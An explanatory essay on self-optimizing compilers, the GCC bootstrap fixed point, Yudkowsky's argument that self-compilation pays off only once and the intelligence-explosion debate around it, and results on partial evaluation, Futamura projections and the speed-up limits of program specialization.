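# The Self-Optimizing Compiler and the Difference Between One-Time and Compounding Gains

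## How an optimizing compiler works and what happens when it compiles itself

A self-optimizing compiler is a program that speeds up other programs and has been run on its own code. This makes the compiler faster, but the programs it produces are no better than before, and running it on itself a second time changes nothing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example in *Recursion, Magic* (2008) to distinguish programs that improve themselves from programs that improve their ability to improve. The example is useful because compilers are ordinary software that engineers have run on themselves for decades, so the outcome is well documented.

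### From source code to machine code

People write programs as source code, which is readable text in a programming language such as C. A processor runs only machine code, a sequence of small instructions encoded as numbers, such as fetching a value from memory, adding two numbers or jumping back to an earlier instruction. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and the user can then run the translated program without the compiler.

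Any piece of source code has many correct translations, and some run faster than others. An ordinary compiler may settle for a literal one. An optimizing compiler improves the program as it translates. Suppose a shop's program adds up an order, with sales tax:

```
for each item in order:
    total = total + item.price * (1 + rate / 100)
```

The tax rate is the same for every item, yet a literal translation works out `1 + rate / 100` again on every pass through the loop. An optimizing compiler can emit machine code that corresponds to this instead:

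```
factor = 1 + rate / 100
for each item in order:
    total = total + item.price * factor
```

For an order of 1,000 items, the processor now does one division instead of 1,000, and the total is exactly the same. Compiler writers call this loop-invariant code motion, where an invariant is an expression whose value stays the same from one pass to the next. The savings grow when loops are nested. *Code Improvement*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, gives an example in which three nested loops fill a table with the products i × j × k. The compiler can move i × j out of the innermost loop. If each loop runs 100 times, that cuts multiplications from 2,000,000 to 1,010,000.

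A real compiler applies dozens of such rewrites. It does arithmetic on known numbers before the program runs, deletes code that can never run, and replaces slow instructions with faster ones. The term "code improvement", preferred in the course notes, is more accurate than "optimizing" because no procedure can find the best version of every program. Compilers also usually keep the method a programmer has chosen. According to the notes, few if any can turn bubblesort, a slow sorting method, into the much faster quicksort.

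### The rule that outputs must stay the same

According to Loyola Marymount University, an optimization should be both safe and profitable. It is profitable if the new code is smaller or faster, and safe if the new code computes the same outputs as the old code from the same inputs. Safety matters most for self-compilation. The programmer has already decided what the program computes, so the compiler may change only how fast the program runs and how much memory it uses.

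The rule excludes even some algebraically correct changes. In school arithmetic, x + (y − z) and (x + y) − z are equal. The course notes give an example in the programming language Swift, using 8-bit integers, which cannot go above 127. With x = 70, y = 80 and z = 30, x + (y − z) gives 120, but (x + y) − z halts the program with an error because x + y is 150. A compiler that replaced the first expression with the second would break a working program.

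Moving a calculation out of a loop carries a similar risk. Suppose the loop in the shop's program divides by a number that happens to be zero, and the order is empty. The original program never reaches the division because there are no items, but the rewritten program divides before the loop starts and crashes. A good compiler therefore moves only expressions it can establish will not fail. In practice, compilers sometimes perform unsafe optimizations and can have bugs, so engineers have to check that they follow this rule.

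### Running speed and output quality

"A faster compiler" can mean one that finishes its own work sooner or one that produces faster programs. Here, "running speed" means how quickly the compiler does its own work, and "output quality" means how fast or small the programs it produces are.

Users often accept slower compilation in exchange for faster programs. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a widely used free compiler with a setting for how much optimization to attempt. According to GCC's *Optimization Levels*, a page on its Ada compiler, turning optimization off gives the shortest compilation times but programs that are "considerably larger and slower". Full optimization gives highly optimized programs but the slowest compilation. However, the most aggressive level often produces larger programs, which may run more slowly than those from the level below.

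*Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (Matt Godbolt, 2025) shows that two compilers, Clang and GCC, can produce machine code of different quality from the same source code. Godbolt wrote a function that counts how many characters in a text fall within a given range, such as the capital letters. The function gets the range's upper and lower limits from a helper function, and these limits do not change during the count. Clang's machine code called the helper once, before the loop. GCC's called it twice for every character, even after Godbolt marked the helper as depending only on its inputs. Both programs count correctly, but for a text of 1,000 characters, Clang's makes one call to the helper and GCC's makes 2,000.

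Running GCC on a faster computer would have shortened compilation, but the compiled program would still have made the 2,000 calls. Godbolt filed a bug report on a similar example, and a GCC maintainer suggested that the extra calls remain because the part of GCC that spots repeated calculations does not handle the type of value the helper returns. To remove them, somebody has to change GCC's source code.

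### A worked example of self-compilation

A compiler is a program, and developers often write it in the same language that it translates. This allows self-compilation, in which the compiler runs on its own source code and produces a new copy of itself. The first working copy has to be made another way, because a compiler that exists only as source code cannot run yet.

Suppose a team has just written the source code of a new optimizing compiler. Their only working compiler is an old one that translates correctly but emits slow machine code.

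The team first compiles the new source with the old compiler, producing copy 1. The old compiler translates the source correctly, so copy 1 contains all the new optimizations and already produces code of the new, higher quality. But copy 1 itself runs slowly, because the old compiler generated its machine code, and it takes 60 seconds to compile the new compiler's source.

Those 60 seconds of compiling produce copy 2. Because the source has not changed, copy 2 goes through the same steps of analysis and makes the same decisions as copy 1. But this time the new optimizer generated the machine code, so copy 2 compiles the same source in 40 seconds, 1.5 times as fast as copy 1. The quality of the output stays the same. If the team gives both copies the source of a spreadsheet program, they emit identical programs, byte for byte.

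The team then uses copy 2 to compile the source again. After 40 seconds, it produces copy 3, which is identical to copy 2. Running speed and output quality are therefore unchanged, and they will stay the same in every later copy.

A little notation makes plain why copy 3 has to match. Write S for the new compiler's source code, and f for the function that S describes, the one that takes any source code and returns optimized machine code. The old compiler computes some other function, g. Then:

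- copy 1 = g(S)
- copy 2 = f(S), because copy 1 computes f
- copy 3 = f(S), because copy 2 also computes f

Copies 1 and 2 are different machine code, but they compute the same function, because the safety rule requires this of any two translations of the same source. They must therefore return the same output when given S. Copy 1 turns S into copy 2, so copy 2 does too. This makes copy 2 a fixed point, meaning a program that produces an identical copy of itself when applied to its own source.

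The derivation assumes that the compiler's output depends only on the source it receives. This is false for compilers that use recorded profiles of earlier runs or stop searching when a time limit expires. The derivation also shows that the 20-second gain came from the new compiler producing faster machine code for this particular program than the old one did. If the old compiler had produced equally good code, copy 1 would have needed 40 seconds from the start, and self-compilation would have gained nothing.

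### The three-stage build of GCC

GCC's developers routinely run the same sequence and use it as a test. According to *Makefile Targets*, in the project's internal manual, the default build on an ordinary machine makes the compiler three times. The machine's existing compiler builds stage 1, stage 1 builds stage 2, and stage 2 builds stage 3. These are copies 1, 2 and 3 of the worked example. The build then compares the object files of stages 2 and 3, which should be identical. Object files contain the machine code that a compiler emits before another tool joins them into a finished program. The build leaves stage 1 out of the comparison because a different compiler produced its machine code.

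Stage 1 can be slow even when the existing compiler is good. According to GCC's installation manual, if the existing compiler is itself a version of GCC, the default settings build stage 1 without optimization. Users can turn optimization on for that stage, which shortens the whole build but raises the risk that a buggy existing compiler will compile stage 1 incorrectly. The developers recommend the full three-stage build because it tests the compiler more thoroughly and may produce a compiler that performs better.

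A mismatch between stages 2 and 3 points to a bug. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source, so they should behave identically, and both were given the same input. If their outputs, stages 2 and 3, differ, at least one of them is not doing what the source prescribes, so some compiler in the chain has broken the safety rule. According to GCC's installation manual, a mismatch usually means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is "a potentially serious bug" that users should investigate and report.

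The fault can also lie with the compiler that started the chain. In *bootstrap4 with 2.95.3*, a message to a GCC help list, Jarc (2002) described building GCC 2.95.3 with the newer 3.1.1. Three object files differed between the stages. Jarc installed the result anyway and used it to build 2.95.3 again, and this time the comparison succeeded. Jarc concluded that 3.1.1 had miscompiled 2.95.3 in the first build. A faulty stage 1 can affect the code in stage 2, and the effects may disappear once a sounder copy does the compiling. The installation manual mentions a four-stage build as one remedy for this.

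A mismatch can occur even when the compiled code is correct. On a few systems, object files always appear different, and users have to switch the comparison off. One developer on the GCC mailing list (2001) reported repeated comparison failures on AIX, IBM's version of Unix, after a change in how GCC stored large integers. The compiler never produced incorrect code, but something in it was non-deterministic, so the same input did not reliably give the same output. Such a compiler can satisfy the safety rule for every program it translates and still fail to reach the fixed point.

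A match between stages 2 and 3 is weaker evidence than a mismatch. The two stages will still match if GCC's source contains a mistake that both reproduce in the same way, or one that affects only programs unlike GCC. The test catches only mistakes that make the compiler behave differently depending on which compiler built it.

The developers of Go, a programming language from Google, rely on the fixed point to skip a step. An older release, Go 1.4, builds the new Go compiler, and the build script contains instructions for then rebuilding the Go tools with that new compiler. Russ Cox left those instructions switched off. According to a comment in the script, the extra round would matter only if a Go compiler built by Go 1.4 emitted different object files from one built by itself, which should not happen unless there is a bug.

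### When programmers add an optimization

The 40 seconds can still fall if somebody edits the source. Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who created Pascal, judged a compiler by how fast it compiled itself, as his former student Michael Franz recalls in *Oberon*. Each new optimization lengthens the source and adds work to every run, but it also speeds up the compiler, which is one of the programs it optimizes. Wirth accepted an optimization only if it saved at least as much time as it added when the compiler compiled itself.

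Suppose an optimization adds 3 seconds of work to a 40-second self-compilation and cuts the running time of every compiled program by 10 percent. The compiler now takes 90 percent of 43 seconds, or 38.7, to compile itself, so Wirth would have kept the optimization. With a cut of 5 percent, it would take about 40.9 seconds, and Wirth would have rejected the optimization even though every other program would have run 5 percent faster. The rule gives up some quality in the compiled code to keep the compiler fast. By Franz's account, this was deliberate, because Wirth wanted adequate machine code from a small, quick compiler. The compiler once stored the names it met in a program in an elegant sorted tree. Wirth replaced the tree with a plain list, which horrified the doctoral students but made the compiler smaller and faster.

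Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C, also had a compiler that compiled itself. His colleague Douglas McIlroy recalled that adding an optimization made the compiler's source longer but could make its machine code shorter, because the compiler then applied the optimization to itself (quoted on a mailing list by Paul W., 2024). Paul W. added that an optimization can also speed up compilation by leaving less code for the compiler's later phases to process. Although a compiler's running speed and the quality of its output are distinct, a programmer can sometimes improve both with one change.

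### Good's intelligence explosion

Wirth and Ritchie had to think of each new optimization themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could do this thinking too. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that people would build it before the end of the twentieth century.

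Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) gives an earlier version of the argument with a weaker requirement, that the machine only be good enough to design a better one. In both versions, the explosion depends on a loop in which each machine builds its successor. Self-compilation has the same loop, but the compiler stops changing once it reaches copy 2.

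## The argument that self-optimization pays only once

In *Recursion, Magic*, posted on 25 November 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky drew a lesson about AI from this stop. The two published their debate as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky was listing reasons a self-improving mind might advance in a sudden jump. One was what he called recursion, in which a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve. He wanted to show that a compiler that compiles itself is not a case of recursion, although it looks like one. Other people have used the same compiler to argue that the jump will never happen.

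### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky argues that an optimizing compiler written in its own language will not keep getting better if someone runs it on itself and uses the optimized result to compile the source again, because optimization must leave a program's outputs unchanged. A compiler does not come close to understanding what a program does or why, so it cannot replace the programmer's function with a better one.

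The second run therefore produces the same code as the first. Yudkowsky concludes that the changes a compiler makes to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself", and that anyone who wants a cascade of self-improvement has to look elsewhere.

As an argument against an intelligence explosion, the example needs two further steps, which Yudkowsky does not take. The whole argument then runs:

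1. An optimizer preserves what a program computes.
2. What a compiler emits depends only on what the compiler computes.
3. So the optimized compiler emits the same code as before, and a second pass changes nothing.
4. A self-improving AI is like this in the relevant respect.
5. So its gains stop after one round.

"What a program computes" means which output it gives for each input, however long it takes. Premise 2 follows almost directly from this definition. A compiler's output is the code it emits, so two compilers that compute the same thing must emit the same code for the same source. The premise can fail only if something besides the source, such as a clock, affects the output.

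### Proof that a second pass changes nothing

The worked example of self-compilation already proves step 3. Copies 1 and 2 both compute f, the function that the source code S describes. Both therefore return f(S) when given S, so copy 3 is identical to copy 2.

This proof does not depend on running time. Copy 2 is not guaranteed to be faster than copy 1, because an optimizer can preserve what a program computes and still make it slower.

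The proof also holds however well the compiler optimizes. If a compiler found the fastest possible machine code for its own source, copy 2 would be the fastest possible version of that compiler, and copy 3 would be identical to it. The copies stop changing because the same function receives the same input twice.

### The conditions of the proof

The proof assumes that the compiler is deterministic, works without a time limit, uses no data from earlier runs and receives the same source each time. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, and the result depends on which one does.

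If a compiler makes some of its choices at random, f(S) is no longer a single program. Copies 2 and 3 may then differ, but copy 3 is as likely to be slower than copy 2 as faster. To get an improvement, somebody has to compare copies and choose among them. A team could make 100 copies and keep the fastest, which would gain some running speed. But the fastest copy would still make the same kinds of random choices when compiling other programs, so its output would be no better on average than the output of the other 99.

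A time limit weakens the proof more, because it makes the compiler's output depend on its running speed. A compiler that stops searching at a deadline uses whatever improvements it has found by then, and a faster copy finds more. Yudkowsky raised this exception and estimated that an initial gain of 20 percent would grow to only 25 percent over all later rounds.

Some compilers use a record of earlier runs, such as a count of how often each part of a program ran, to decide which parts are worth optimizing. The output is then f(S, D), where S is the source and D is the record. If the engineers keep D fixed, the copies stop changing, as before. If they collect a new record from each copy, a second pass can differ from the first. Simple counts should soon stop changing, because every copy follows the same steps in the source when given the same work. Measured running times, however, can differ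 from one copy to the next.

Each time a programmer edits the source, the sequence of copies starts again. An edit can improve the quality of the compiler's output, but self-compilation does not improve it further. Wirth and Ritchie improved their compilers over time by continuing to edit them.

### Optimizing the optimized program

There is another way to run an optimizer on itself, which the proof does not cover. Suppose an optimizer reads and writes the same language, so that its output can serve as its next input. The input then changes from one pass to the next, and several passes can pay. Take this fragment of a program:

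```
if 3 - 3 > 0:
    print(build_report())
```

Suppose that each pass of the optimizer first deletes code that can never run and then does arithmetic on known numbers. The first pass deletes nothing, but it computes that 3 − 3 is not greater than 0, so the second pass can delete the whole fragment. If no other part of the program uses `build_report`, a third pass can delete that function too.

An optimizer can also be run repeatedly on its own output. This process ends if every pass that changes the program removes at least one instruction, because a program of 500 instructions can then change at most 500 times. Every version computes the same function, so if the program is the optimizer itself, it may get faster over several rounds, but the code it produces for other programs never improves. The claim that self-optimization pays only once is therefore exactly true for recompiling the same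 source, but an optimizer that works on its own output may get faster a few more times.

### Whether an AI is like a compiler

The proof nearly settles steps 1 to 3, since anyone who rejects them has to show that one of the conditions fails. The dispute is about premise 4. The proof carries over to an AI only if the AI resembles the compiler in its improver, the part that proposes and selects changes to the system. Self-compilation can change how fast the compiler's improver works but not which improvements it finds, and premise 4 amounts to the claim that a self-improving AI has the same limitation. The main reply is that an AI could redesign its improver as well as speed it up.

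Rejecting premise 4 removes the proof that the gains must stop, but they may still stop for other reasons. *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) describes a program that Perry wrote for his 1984 doctorate. One copy of the program altered a second copy and scored it on a task such as finding a short route through many cities. The improved copy then replaced the first and took over making alterations. Unlike self-compilation, this process could change which alterations the improver would try. Perry hoped for exponential growth, but the program ran out of improvements after two or three rounds. Finney did not conclude that self-improvement is impossible, because the program started weak and had only a few ways of changing itself.

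After enough such failures, researchers came to call the belief that a machine could learn and improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007) discussed this supposed fallacy in *Self-improving AI*, granting that many learning systems had stalled but treating it as an open question whether all possible ones would. Premise 4 is the same generalization, with a compiler as its example. Hall rejected it, mainly because science as a whole shows no sign of an upper limit on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could be used to build an artificial scientific community. However, Hall thought that unlimited feedback would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expected a slower takeoff than some writers feared.

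To rule out an explosion, premise 4 also has to be true of every self-improving AI that anyone could build, because a single exception is enough to keep the possibility open. Yudkowsky claimed only that exceptions should be possible. In a 2006 mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he wrote that it should be possible to construct "some classes of minds" whose improvements strengthen the process that improves them.

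That leaves the question of how likely the exception is. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) lists Yudkowsky's positions without defending them, including that an AI past a certain point in its development would improve itself enormously. A commenter recalled his view that most AIs would not explode, even if they modified themselves as a self-optimizing compiler does, and asked why he did not predict that none would. Yudkowsky called the question reasonable and referred the commenter to his other essays on self-improvement. His case for an explosion depends on those essays, because he uses the compiler only as an example of a program that does not explode.

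### The history of the example

Yudkowsky compared compilers with self-improving AI at least nine years before *Recursion, Magic*, but at first he gave a different reason why the improvement stops. In his reply to Finney, *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (1999), he wrote that there was a long way between a "self-optimizing compiler" and a seed AI, his term for an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself upward. He thought Perry's program had stalled because its limited set of rules could make only a limited set of improvements. Once it had made them, the new rules might work faster but could not find new kinds of improvement. In his view, more speed would have given Perry's program the same results sooner, whereas for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, more speed changed the kind of thinking it did.

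This explanation, based on a limited repertoire, differs from the one in the proof. A program with few techniques can use them up over several rounds, as Perry's did, but a compiler that recompiles the same source stops improving after exactly one round, however many techniques it has. The two explanations are easy to confuse because both apply to an ordinary compiler.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky also included the self-optimizing compiler in a timeline of technologies leading to smarter-than-human intelligence, in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000. "Self-optimizing compiler" is stage 2.2.9, and the sequence continues to "Transcendence" at 2.2.14. This is compatible with the later argument, since a program that cannot undergo an intelligence explosion may still help build one that can.

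Yudkowsky made the comparison in print before the 2008 post, in *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), a chapter in a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. He says he wrote it in 2002. The chapter divides self-improvement into stages. At the lowest, an AI applies a fixed set of routines until it has used every opportunity they can detect, much as an optimizing compiler does. At the highest, some of the AI's improvements make it smarter, so it sees possibilities it could not see before. Yudkowsky writes that a compiler "leaves the program constant", and warns that an AI that starts without enough intelligence would remain "nothing more than an optimizing compiler". The chapter thus contains premise 1 and the contrast with AI. But in this passage Yudkowsky treats the compiler's improvements as coming from outside the program and does not run the compiler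 on its own source, so the argument about a second pass is missing.

Tim Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* (2008) also predates Yudkowsky's post. Tyler, who had worked on software for reorganizing programs, argued that Good's explosion needed only an intelligent system that could modify its own methods, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that people working with machines already formed such a system. His examples were refactoring tools, which rearrange source code without changing what it does, and high-level languages, which leave much of the detailed work of programming to machines. He expected machines to take over the rest gradually, with people reviewing machine-written code less and less often, so the explosion would have no sudden start.

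In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, in December 2008, Tyler and Yudkowsky argued over who had first made the point that self-improvement need not lead to a cascade. Tyler had given the example of a machine that might learn to optimize FOR loops, a common way of repeating instructions, and apply this to all of its own code. It would have improved itself in one limited way, but this need not lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky answered that he had made exactly this point with the self-optimizing compiler, and suggested that Tyler had read it, forgotten it and then thought he had invented it. Tyler replied that his own essay dated from 3 February and Yudkowsky's from 25 November.

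Yudkowsky pointed out that Tyler's essay mentioned neither FOR loops nor a compiler that gains nothing from a second round. Tyler answered, "I never mentioned self-optimizing compilers, and you never mentioned FOR loops." He preferred to think about refactoring because programmers continually refactor changing code, whereas nobody can usefully compile a compiled program repeatedly. Another commenter defended Tyler by quoting a line about machines that compile high-level languages, taken from Tyler's spoken synopsis of the essay.

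The texts support part of what each of them said. Neither the essay nor the synopsis describes a compiler that runs on itself, so Yudkowsky was right that they don't contain the argument about a second round. But Tyler had not claimed that argument, and his essay does show that he was writing about software that improves software nine months before Yudkowsky's post. In Tyler's FOR-loop example, the machine stops because it has only one trick, which is closer to Yudkowsky's 1999 explanation than to his 2008 one.

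The two men also disagreed about what would come next. Tyler thought tools that rewrite code were part of an explosion already in progress, made up of very many small steps. Yudkowsky thought we could learn little from such tools about a system that could improve its own ability to improve. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compared the compiler's single gain to buying one bond and spending the interest. Hanson replied in the comments that it was an open question which sorts of AI, if any, would have the kind of feedback Yudkowsky described.

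Ted Chiang's 2021 essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" uses compilers that compile themselves to argue against an intelligence explosion, according to a published reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*. The reply calls the compiler "quite a good analogy" but argues that computers will probably improve themselves anyway, because an improvement process can start with very small gains and go a long way if it can keep repeating them.

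## What is proved about programs that specialize themselves

Compiler writers run their programs on themselves partly as a test. Researchers in partial evaluation, a branch of computer science, do it to create new programs. They have proved how much faster the standard methods can make a program.

### Specializing a program

Many programs take one input that stays fixed for many runs and another that changes every time. A specializer, or partial evaluator, takes such a program and its fixed input, and returns a new program that needs only the changing input. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, describe this as doing in two steps what a computer ordinarily does in one. The new program is often much faster than the general one.

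Take a program that raises x to the power n, where n is a whole number of at least 1:

```
power(n, x):
    if n == 1:
        return x
    return x * power(n - 1, x)
```

Suppose n is always 3. The tests and subtractions depend only on n, so the specializer can carry them out in advance. The multiplications depend on x, which is still unknown, so the specializer copies them into the new program:

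```
power3(x):
    return x * x * x
```

To cube a number, `power` needs three tests, two subtractions and two multiplications, as well as the calls to itself. `power3` needs only the two multiplications.

The specializer `mix` takes a program p and its known input s, and returns a program r = mix(p, s) such that r(d) = p(s, d) for every value d of the remaining input.

This definition does not require r to be fast. A trivial specializer could satisfy it by adding one line to the original program, `power3(x) = power(3, x)`, which saves no work. *MIX* (Jones, Sestoft and Sondergaard, 1989) points out that the speed of the new program depends entirely on the transformations somebody has built into the specializer and its strategies for applying them.

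### The three Futamura projections

An interpreter runs source code without compiling it first. It reads an instruction, works out which operation the instruction calls for, carries it out and moves on. Here is one for a toy language with two instructions:

```
interpret(program, x):
    for each instruction in program:
        if instruction is "double": x = x * 2
        if instruction is "add one": x = x + 1
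    return x
```

Interpreters are easier to write than compilers, but they spend much of their time on bookkeeping. In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw that a specializer could remove it. If the toy program is "double, add one", specializing the interpreter to it leaves only this:

```
target(x):
    x = x * 2
    x = x + 1
    return x
```

The loop and the tests are gone, leaving a compiled version of the toy program. In general, the first Futamura projection is target = mix(int, source), where `int` is an interpreter and `source` is a program in the language it interprets. By the definition of mix, target(d) = int(source, d), which is the output of the source program on input d.

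Compiling a hundred programs this way means running mix a hundred times with the same interpreter. But mix is itself a program with two inputs, so one can specialize it to the interpreter. The result is compiler = mix(mix, int), the second projection. Given a source program, it returns the target program mix(int, source), so it works as a compiler even though nobody wrote it by hand.

The same specialization step can be applied again when someone needs compilers for many languages. Each compiler is produced by running mix on mix and a different interpreter, int, so the first input is always mix. Specializing mix to that input gives the third projection, cogen = mix(mix, mix), which is a compiler generator. Given an interpreter, cogen returns mix(mix, int), the compiler for that language.

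This derivation doesn't require the input of cogen to be an interpreter. For any program p with two inputs, cogen(p) = mix(mix, p). If p is mix, then cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix), which is cogen. So cogen, applied to the specializer it came from, produces an identical copy of itself, much as copy 2 of the compiler does when given its own source code. A different input can still produce something new. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) gives the example of a generator that accepts programs written in C. If it receives a specializer for Python programs that is written in C, it returns a compiler generator for Python.

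Making a specializer work on itself took more than a decade. Sestoft (1985) describes how he, Neil Jones and Harald Søndergaard built mix for this purpose at the University of Copenhagen in 1984. It appears to have been the first specializer to succeed.

Self-application, as used in the second and third projections, makes compilation and compiler generation faster but does not improve the compiled code. Jones and colleagues note that running mix on an interpreter and a program yields the same target program, character for character, as running the generated compiler on that program. The generated compiler is faster because it is a version of mix with the work on one interpreter already done. Likewise, cogen produces the same compilers as mix in less time.

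### Measured speed-ups

Programs compiled by mix ran up to ten times as fast as they did under an interpreter. Specialization also speeds up programs that are not interpreters. *Partial evaluation, program specialization, run-time compilation*, a University of Washington course page, reports that a ray tracer, which draws a scene by following rays of light, ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast after it was specialized to the scene. A program for the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, ran 1.5 to 4 times as fast.

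Interpreters in everyday use gain about as much. In *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, Fallin and Bernstein (2024) built a specializer that accepts existing interpreters almost unchanged. It made JavaScript programs run 2.17 times as fast in SpiderMonkey, an industrial JavaScript engine, and Lua programs 1.84 times as fast. The work on Lua took three hours. Fallin and Bernstein used only the first projection and regard the other two as less tractable.

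Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Compiling WebAssembly Concolic Execution with Staging, Continuations, and Snapshots (Extended Version)*. They specialized an interpreter that searches for bugs by working out which inputs would send a program down paths it has not yet taken. On 184 test programs, the specialized version was on average 29.4 times as fast as WASP, an existing interpreter for the same job. Some of that speedup may come from a better interpreter rather than from specialization, because WASP is not the interpreter they specialized and it handles jumps particularly slowly.

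These factors depend on how much avoidable work the original program did. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) states a theorem about the limiting case, for a simple programming language and a natural interpreter written in that same language. Specializing the interpreter to a program can yield a target that runs at least as fast as the program itself on every input. When it does, all the overhead of interpretation is gone, so specializing again cannot remove any more.

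### Why standard specializers give at most a linear speed-up

Suppose we cube every number in a list. Not counting the calls and the work of going through the list, `power` needs 7,000 operations for 1,000 numbers and `power3` needs 2,000. For a million numbers, they need 7 million and 2 million. The specialized program is 3.5 times as fast whatever the length of the list.

Jones proved that this holds in general for a simple specializer, and L. O. Andersen and C. K. Gomard analysed such speed-ups in 1992. If r is the result of specializing p to s, then there is a number k, which may depend on p and s but not on d, such that p takes at most k times as long on s and d as r takes on d. Computer scientists call this a linear speed-up.

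To see why, we can divide p's steps into those that depend only on s and those that also depend on d. The specialized program r must still carry out every step that depends on d. Between two such steps, p may run a stretch of steps that depend only on s, which r skips. The specializer worked through every such stretch and finished, so there are only finitely many different stretches, and one of them is the longest. If the longest has L steps, p takes at most about L + 1 steps for each step of r. In the cubing example, L is 5 (three tests and two subtractions). A longer list increases the number of these stretches but not their length.

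The proof assumes that the specializer finishes, which is not guaranteed. It also covers only the running time of r on a simple machine, not the time spent on specialization or the effects of caches and parallel processors.

The bound also compares running times for a fixed s, and k can be large. *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)* (Jones, 2012) gives the example of searching a text for a pattern. The obvious method compares the pattern with the text letter by letter at each position, so it may read the same letters many times. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt method avoids going back in the text and can be faster by a factor proportional to the pattern's length. For a long pattern, that factor may be in the hundreds, but the speed-up is still linear because it does not grow with the length of the text.

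The bound also assumes that the specializer works through every step of p that depends only on s. Jones and colleagues describe a program that breaks the bound because the specializer can skip such steps. The program receives x and y, pairs x with the result of a calculation on x, and is then meant to return only x. The calculation never ends, so the program never returns anything. A specializer that knows x is 7 may detect that the second half of the pair is not needed and emit a program that immediately returns 7. The speed-up is infinite, but strictly speaking the new program is incorrect, because it stops where the original did not.

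How a language evaluates a function's inputs partly determines whether such shortcuts are possible. *Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups* (2002) proves that rewriting a program with the basic equations of functional programming cannot change its speed by more than a constant factor if the language evaluates each input before passing it on, or at most once, when first needed. But if the language evaluates an input again at every use, a single rewrite can change how running time grows with the size of the problem.

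Finally, the bound compares the compiled program with the interpreter running the source program, not with the source program running directly. *Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics* (2026) cites earlier work by Jones for the point that the gain over running the source program directly can be more than linear, because the compiled program inherits the way the interpreter computes. For example, if an interpreter stores the result of every function call and looks it up when the same call comes again, a program compiled from it will do so too, and may be far faster than its source. The large gain then comes from the work of whoever wrote the interpreter, not from the specializer.

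The linear bound also applies when the specializer specializes itself. In mix(mix, int), the program p is mix, the known input is the interpreter, and the remaining input is the source program. The generated compiler is therefore faster than mix by at most a constant factor, no matter how long the source program is.

### Stronger transformations

Supercompilation, developed by the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, can remove more work than partial evaluation. It traces a program's execution with unknown inputs and uses the outcome of each test to simplify later steps. But *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) cites a proof by Morten Heine Sørensen that positive supercompilation, a standard version, also gives at most a linear speed-up unless it merges identical expressions.

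When a supercompiler merges identical calls, the gain can be exponential. In Hamilton's example, a function makes the same call twice at every level of recursion, so its running time doubles each time the input grows by one. After the two calls are merged, running time grows only in proportion to the input. Hamilton found very few useful programs that gain this much, since programmers are unlikely to write anything so wasteful.

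Hamilton's method, distillation, can exceed the linear bound without merging. A simple way to reverse a list is to reverse everything after the first item and put the first item at the end. In many functional languages, reaching the end means going through the whole list, so reversing 1,000 items takes 999 + 998 + ... + 1 steps, or 499,500. A faster program moves the items one at a time onto the front of a new list, which takes 1,000 steps. Distillation turns the first program into the second automatically. A supercompiler finds repetition by comparing expressions, while distillation compares the whole trees of steps that a supercompiler produces from them. Distillation can therefore combine two passes through a list into one at every level of the reversal, and each combination saves more on a longer list.

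Hamilton extends this to a hierarchy in which each transformer uses the one below it. Level 1 is supercompilation and level 2 is distillation. Without merging, the greatest possible speed-up at level k, for an input of size n, is proportional to n<sup>k−1</sup>. This is a constant factor at level 1, a factor proportional to n at level 2 and n² at level 3. The method grows stronger at every level, but Hamilton found few further improvements above level 2, again because programmers seldom write programs wasteful enough to benefit from the stronger methods.

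Other methods avoid the bound by waiting until d is known. *Runtime Repeated Recursion Unfolding in CHR* (2023) describes one that rewrites a program while it runs. An earlier method rewrote the program in advance for calls up to a fixed number of steps, and its advantage shrank to a constant factor for larger calls. The newer method can fit the rewriting to the size of each call.

Applying a distiller to itself still does not change the quality of the programs it produces. Distillation preserves what a program computes, so the distilled distiller may run much faster, but it returns the same programs as before.

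### The full employment theorem

According to the half-jokingly named "full employment theorem" for compiler writers, no compiler can produce the best possible version of every program, so there is always a better compiler to write.

Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect compiler, C, which always finishes and always returns the shortest program equivalent to its source. For a program that runs forever and prints nothing, the shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps to itself. Now write a program P that does the following:

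1. Run C on P's own source code.
2. If C returns the one-instruction loop, stop.
3. Otherwise, run forever.

Suppose a correct compiler C always returns the shortest program equivalent to its input. A program P could then run C on P's own source code, stop if C returns the shortest infinite loop, and run forever otherwise. P can use its own source code because of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which Jones examines in detail. If C returns the loop, P stops, so C has replaced a program that stops with one that never does and is not correct. If C returns anything else, P runs forever, so its shortest equivalent is the loop, and C has not returned it.

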